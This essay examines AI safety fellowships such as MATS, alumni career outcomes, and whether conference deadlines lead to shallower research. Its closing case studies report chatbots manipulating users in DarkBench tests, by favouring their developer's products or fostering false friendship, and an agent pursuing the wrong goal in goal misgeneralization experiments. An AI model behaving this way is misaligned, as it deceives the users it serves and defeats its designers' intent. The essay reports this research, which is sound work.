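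A survey of MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 responses. When asked what MATS had done for them, 32 people named skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concluded that alumni mention skills less often than connections and credentials, but skills were the most common answer in its own count. A stronger résumé could mean having a paper to list, or just having MATS on it. The survey was also voluntary, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to fill it in. The same caution applies to MATS's claim, in a recruiting message for summer 2026, that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. MATS did not explain how it had counted them.

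Most fellows in the extension that MATS ran from April to July 2024 had published something, so their later work gives a closer look at what happens after publication. About five months after the extension ended, 61% of those who replied (11 of 18) were working full-time on AI safety. Half of the cohort didn't reply, so the share for the whole cohort could be anywhere from 31% to 81%. Some of those working full-time may not have had an employer, since a third of the respondents were independent researchers, who usually live on grants. Another 22% were doing PhDs, and 17% had no job. MATS gives the share at established safety organisations as 6% in its summary and about 17% further down, so it was either one person or three.

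Most of these fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. MATS found no clear case of one who did. One person joined such a company, but in a technical job outside safety. Publishing was not enough to get these fellows the jobs they wanted within five months, but that is a short time to find a job, and a small group from a single year can't show that papers don't help at frontier labs. Many fellows worried about job adverts that asked for three to five years of engineering experience, which a workshop paper can't replace. Mentors also seem to regard the lab job as the higher bar. In one MATS cohort, they judged that 77% of 56 fellows could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but only 41% could get an offer from a lab's safety team.

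None of these surveys has a comparison group, so they can't show that papers help careers. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and roughly 120 received offers, so those who got in were already unusually promising. Many would have found work in the field even without MATS or a paper. Within a cohort, the fellows who finish a paper are probably more skilled and determined, and have more attentive mentors. The same mentor may co-author the paper, write the reference and know the person who is hiring. Fellows with papers would therefore be more likely to get jobs even if employers never read the papers.

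Workshop organisers could run a better test by comparing authors whose papers scored just above the line for acceptance with those whose papers fell just below it. The two groups should be much alike, so a difference in their careers a year or two later would be decent evidence that acceptance itself helps. A workshop with 43 papers would have too few near the line, but one with 801 might have enough. MATS could make a similar comparison with the 63 or so people it put on the waiting list for summer 2026, although that would measure the value of the whole fellowship and not of a paper.

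## Whether deadlines make the research shallower

Critics of conference deadlines often fail to separate two complaints, that deadlines change which questions people choose and that they lead people to do worse work on the questions they have chosen. Only the second problem is easy to fix. NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, so a fellow who skipped a check in August can run it in October and extend the paper. But if the fellow picked a minor question because it fitted the summer, adding experiments won't make it a major one.

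### Which questions people choose

The complaint about questions rests on a chain of steps:

1. A workshop stops taking papers on a fixed date.
2. A fellow who wants a paper counts back from that date and finds, say, eight weeks.
3. The fellow drops any question that might not give a result in eight weeks, including those where nobody can tell in advance how long the answer will take.
4. The questions that survive mostly come with existing code, a known method and a kind of result that reviewers recognise.
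5. If hundreds of fellows choose this way every year, the field gets many small answers and few attempts at its harder problems.

Some people choose projects to fit a deadline. In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, a blog post from early 2020, Yoshua Bengio recalled students who came to him two months before a deadline and asked for an idea they could finish in time.

But fellows are short of time mostly because the programme itself is short. In the spring and summer of 2026, aiming for a workshop took at most three weeks from fellows' projects, and a question that needs a year was out of reach anyway. The workshop mainly adds the requirement that reviewers be able to judge the result in a few pages, which is a reason not to spend the ten weeks learning a difficult area. The complaint that deadlines make research shallower is stronger in the MATS extension phase,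 where fellows have six to twelve months and could take on a longer question, but a conference date might tempt them not to.

Katherine Lee (2018), in *Submit to journals*, thinks the cycle of conference deadlines crowds out foundational work, such as developing metrics, doing theory, surveying a subfield or settling what it means for a model to be "interpretable". In the year before she wrote, the main-track deadlines for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS fell on 27 October, 9 February and 18 May, so anyone who submitted to each in turn had a little over three months per project. Researchers who aren't ready in time can send the same project to the next conference, but Lee points out that this is different from planning a six-month project, because they still chose a question to fit three months.

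Lee's evidence is her own observations, and she was writing about people who face one main-track deadline after another. In her ideal system, journals would judge finished work and conferences would prioritise workshops on research in progress. Her criticism applies to a fellow who goes from programme to programme and picks a new ten-week question each time, but using a workshop to get comments on the first part of a longer project is roughly what she recommends.

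There are hints that safety research leans towards questions that suit papers. Arb Research collected around 800 links for its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, and admits that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things people can already write a paper on. That describes the review's coverage, which may have missed less legible work because Arb used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry. The review could still affect what people choose to work on. One of its purposes is to show new researchers their options, and a newcomer who takes a topic from it will mostly be choosing among topics that are ready for papers.

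Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that work on highly legible problems could do more harm than good. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and assumes that they are unlikely to allow an AI system to be deployed while such a problem is plainly unsolved. Solving the problem would therefore bring more powerful systems sooner and leave researchers less time for the problems that leaders have overlooked. Dai adds that problems obscure to leaders are more likely to be obscure to researchers and funders too. Workshop reviewers are researchers, so a fellow working on such a problem would presumably find it harder to get a paper accepted.

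One forum user who replied to Dai doubted that leaders hold back from deploying AI systems at all. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". If leaders deploy systems regardless, solving the problems they can see doesn't speed up deployment, and it makes the systems safer. Dai also mentions the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's counterargument that work on legible problems sometimes builds the knowledge and skills needed for less legible ones. This seems especially relevant to newcomers, who need problems to learn on.

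Neither Lee nor Dai names Apart, MATS, SPAR or ERA, and Dai's post doesn't discuss deadlines. If Dai is right, spending five years on a legible problem would be at least as misguided as spending ten weeks on it. Dai also thinks making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it, and a short paper with a vivid demonstration can sometimes make a problem legible.

### How carefully they do the work

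Researchers tend to leave checks until the end of a project, so checks are the first work they cut when time runs short. Lee describes researchers who neglect critical experiments and leave the writing to the last hours. In the weeks before a deadline, shared computers are overloaded, and colleagues are too busy with their own submissions to read anyone else's. The same could easily happen on a small scale in a fellowship. If a whole cohort aims for the same Saturday in August, every fellow wants comments from a mentor in the same week.

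Bengio, who sat on the NeurIPS advisory board and the ICLR board, thought the rush had led people to submit papers they would once have held back. Some of these contained errors or lacked rigour, and others were merely incremental. He also thought that once a conference had accepted a half-baked paper, authors often moved on to the next one without fixing it. This weakens the reply that fellows can always extend a workshop paper. A fellow whose stipend, computing budget and weekly calls with a mentor have ended is also worse placed to do so than a PhD student.

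Bengio gave no figures on errors, and his post is nearly seven years old. He was also describing main-track papers, which bring researchers larger rewards than workshop papers do. The technology news site Synced (2020) reported that he saw "publish or perish" as the fundamental problem. If that is right, abolishing deadlines would remove only part of the pressure, because researchers would still want to publish more papers.

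Newer figures on AI conferences measure strain rather than the depth of the research. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, found that the number of AI papers per professor had more than doubled in a decade, to over 4.5 a year. But professors publish with their students, so larger research groups would raise the figure even if nobody worked faster. Chen and colleagues also collected 405 threads from a machine learning forum on Reddit. More than 71% of the posts about conferences were negative, and 35% contained words related to mental health. But people often go to Reddit to complain, and an unhappy author can still write a careful paper. Chen and colleagues do say that less deadline pressure "encourages deeper, more thoughtful research", but they are arguing for a conference system that they propose and have not tested.

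The best evidence that hurry lowers quality comes from biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and deposit them in a public database, which scores each structure on objective measures such as how fine a detail the data can resolve. Hill and Stein used facts available before each project began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers on it, to predict how many citations the structure would receive. Scientists finished structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations over two months sooner than those at the 10th, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, that drop would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

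Promising proteins might be harder to work on. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to cover a wide variety of proteins, and who care less about publishing first. If difficulty explained the whole result, the quality of these groups' work should have fallen just as much on promising proteins, but it fell less. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how much competition researchers from several fields would expect on a project. Those who expected more competition worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

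The pressure in this study is the fear that a rival will publish first, which is different from the pressure of a fixed date. A biologist in a race gains from every week saved, whereas a fellow gains nothing by finishing before the workshop's deadline and can use every day up to it. Some fellows also worry that somebody will beat them to a result, but they would have that worry without a workshop. So there is no good reason to expect a drop of 0.7 standard deviations in workshop papers. Fellows probably do save time in the same way, though. Researchers in several fields save time by checking their work less, and machine learning researchers are unlikely to be an exception.

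Rushed work is also cheaper to fix in AI than in structural biology. Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality in the protein structures, but they usually had to run a whole new experiment, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. A fellow can often rerun a language model experiment with more samples in a few days. But someone has to want to do it, and a workshop paper that few people read may never attract a second team the way an important protein does.

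### What happens without a deadline

If they didn't write a hurried paper, many fellows might not finish anything. Conference deadlines gave MATS fellows a focus during the 2024 extension, which otherwise had little or no formal structure. Some fellows struggled with motivation and productivity. MATS thought fellows tend to focus on hands-on tasks, and that many would benefit from planning their projects around conference deadlines.

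This advice is based on interviews and feedback from a small group. MATS did not report a comparison between fellows who worked towards a deadline and those who didn't. The benefits it had in mind were consistent progress and legible output, and a fellow can achieve both while writing a shallow paper.

The same fellows' accounts also support the critics. Many felt far from publishable results after ten weeks, and said the extension was often the only place where they produced legible work. They described the main programme as a "melting pot of ideas", where they learned about the field and started a project. They finished the experiments and wrote them up in the extension. A workshop deadline in the eighth or tenth week would have fallen before most of that work. To meet it, a fellow would have had to submit early results or commit to a question in the first few days, before learning which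 questions were worth asking.

However, these people had applied for more time, and fellows who were satisfied after ten weeks had less reason to apply. The applicants may also have been thinking of a full-length paper.

Comparing the 2026 MATS cohorts could help show whether deadlines affect the research. Only the summer cohort finished close to a workshop deadline. If deadlines strongly influence the choice of question, the summer projects should rely on existing benchmarks and code more often than the other cohorts' projects. The comparison would be rough, since a summer programme probably attracts more students.

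Projects can also run out of time when no conference is involved. AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings newcomers together in online research teams, ran a four-month camp in 2021 that ended with a weekend of presentations. One of its six teams tried to make neural networks easier to interpret by dividing them into modules, and "ran out of time before fitting all the pieces together". Another had promising early results from a model that still needed improvement. Most of the teams were continuing their work when the camp published its summary, so some may have made more progress afterwards.

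### Two projects that went further

Another team from that camp got its paper into an ICML workshop and a later version into the ICML main track. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an AI agent on a simple platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the team moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had kept its skills but was pursuing the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

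Safety researchers had already discussed this kind of failure in theory, but these were the first experiments to demonstrate it. In Dai's terms, a four-month project had made an obscure problem more legible, at least to other researchers.

At first the team used the idea of an agent's goal informally and treated a formal definition as outside the project's scope. The main-track version, which appeared in 2022, about a year after the first, includes one. The definition compares two explanations of what the agent does in the new setting, one in which it is an agent pursuing some reward and one in which it is a device that follows a policy without pursuing anything. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and its behaviour is on average more probable under the first explanation. The team tested this definition in a small grid world. By then the authors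 included Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, whose earlier work the definition builds on, and David Krueger, who later urged other safety researchers to write for machine learning venues.

This history fits Lee's account quite well. The short project produced demonstrations, and the team did the work of defining terms, which she thought short cycles crowd out, only when it had more time. But publishing early didn't stop the team from doing that work. The case is weaker evidence about fellows who aim for a workshop from the start, since there is no sign that the camp planned the project around one.

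According to VentureBeat, Apart Research's DarkBench also began in a series of AI safety hackathons and later became formal research led by Esben Kran, then Apart's chief executive. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to test whether chatbots manipulate their users, for example by favouring their developer's products or encouraging a false sense of friendship. Across the 14 models tested, manipulative behaviour appeared in 48% of conversations on average. ICLR selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2025, which only a small share of accepted papers receive.

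The DarkBench team did work that a rushed project might have skipped. They experimented with nine kinds of manipulation before settling on six. Three models from different companies graded the answers, in case one was biased towards models from its own family, and human experts reviewed samples of the grading. DarkBench is also a metric, one of the things Lee feared researchers would neglect. It is unclear how long the project took from the first hackathon to the finished paper, so we can't infer from it what a team can do in a given number of weeks. It also wasn't a typical newcomers' project, as three of the six authors, including Kran, gave Apart as their affiliation.

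People cite these two projects because they turned out well, so the projects can't show what a typical one loses by working to a deadline. DarkBench is a rare success among hundreds of sprint projects at Apart, and the goal misgeneralization team was one of six.

Suppose that seven in every hundred projects would be good enough for a main conference if nobody hurried, and that hurrying lowers the quality of every project by half a standard deviation. If project quality follows a bell curve, about two of the hundred would still be good enough. Anyone who looked only at those two would see good papers and couldn't tell that there would have been five more without the hurry.

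The goal misgeneralization team also had about a year to improve its first version, time that most projects never get. It is hard to detect afterwards what those projects lost to their deadlines. If a fellow skips a check, readers may not find out unless somebody repeats the experiment, and if a fellow drops a harder question in the first week, there is no paper on that question to examine.
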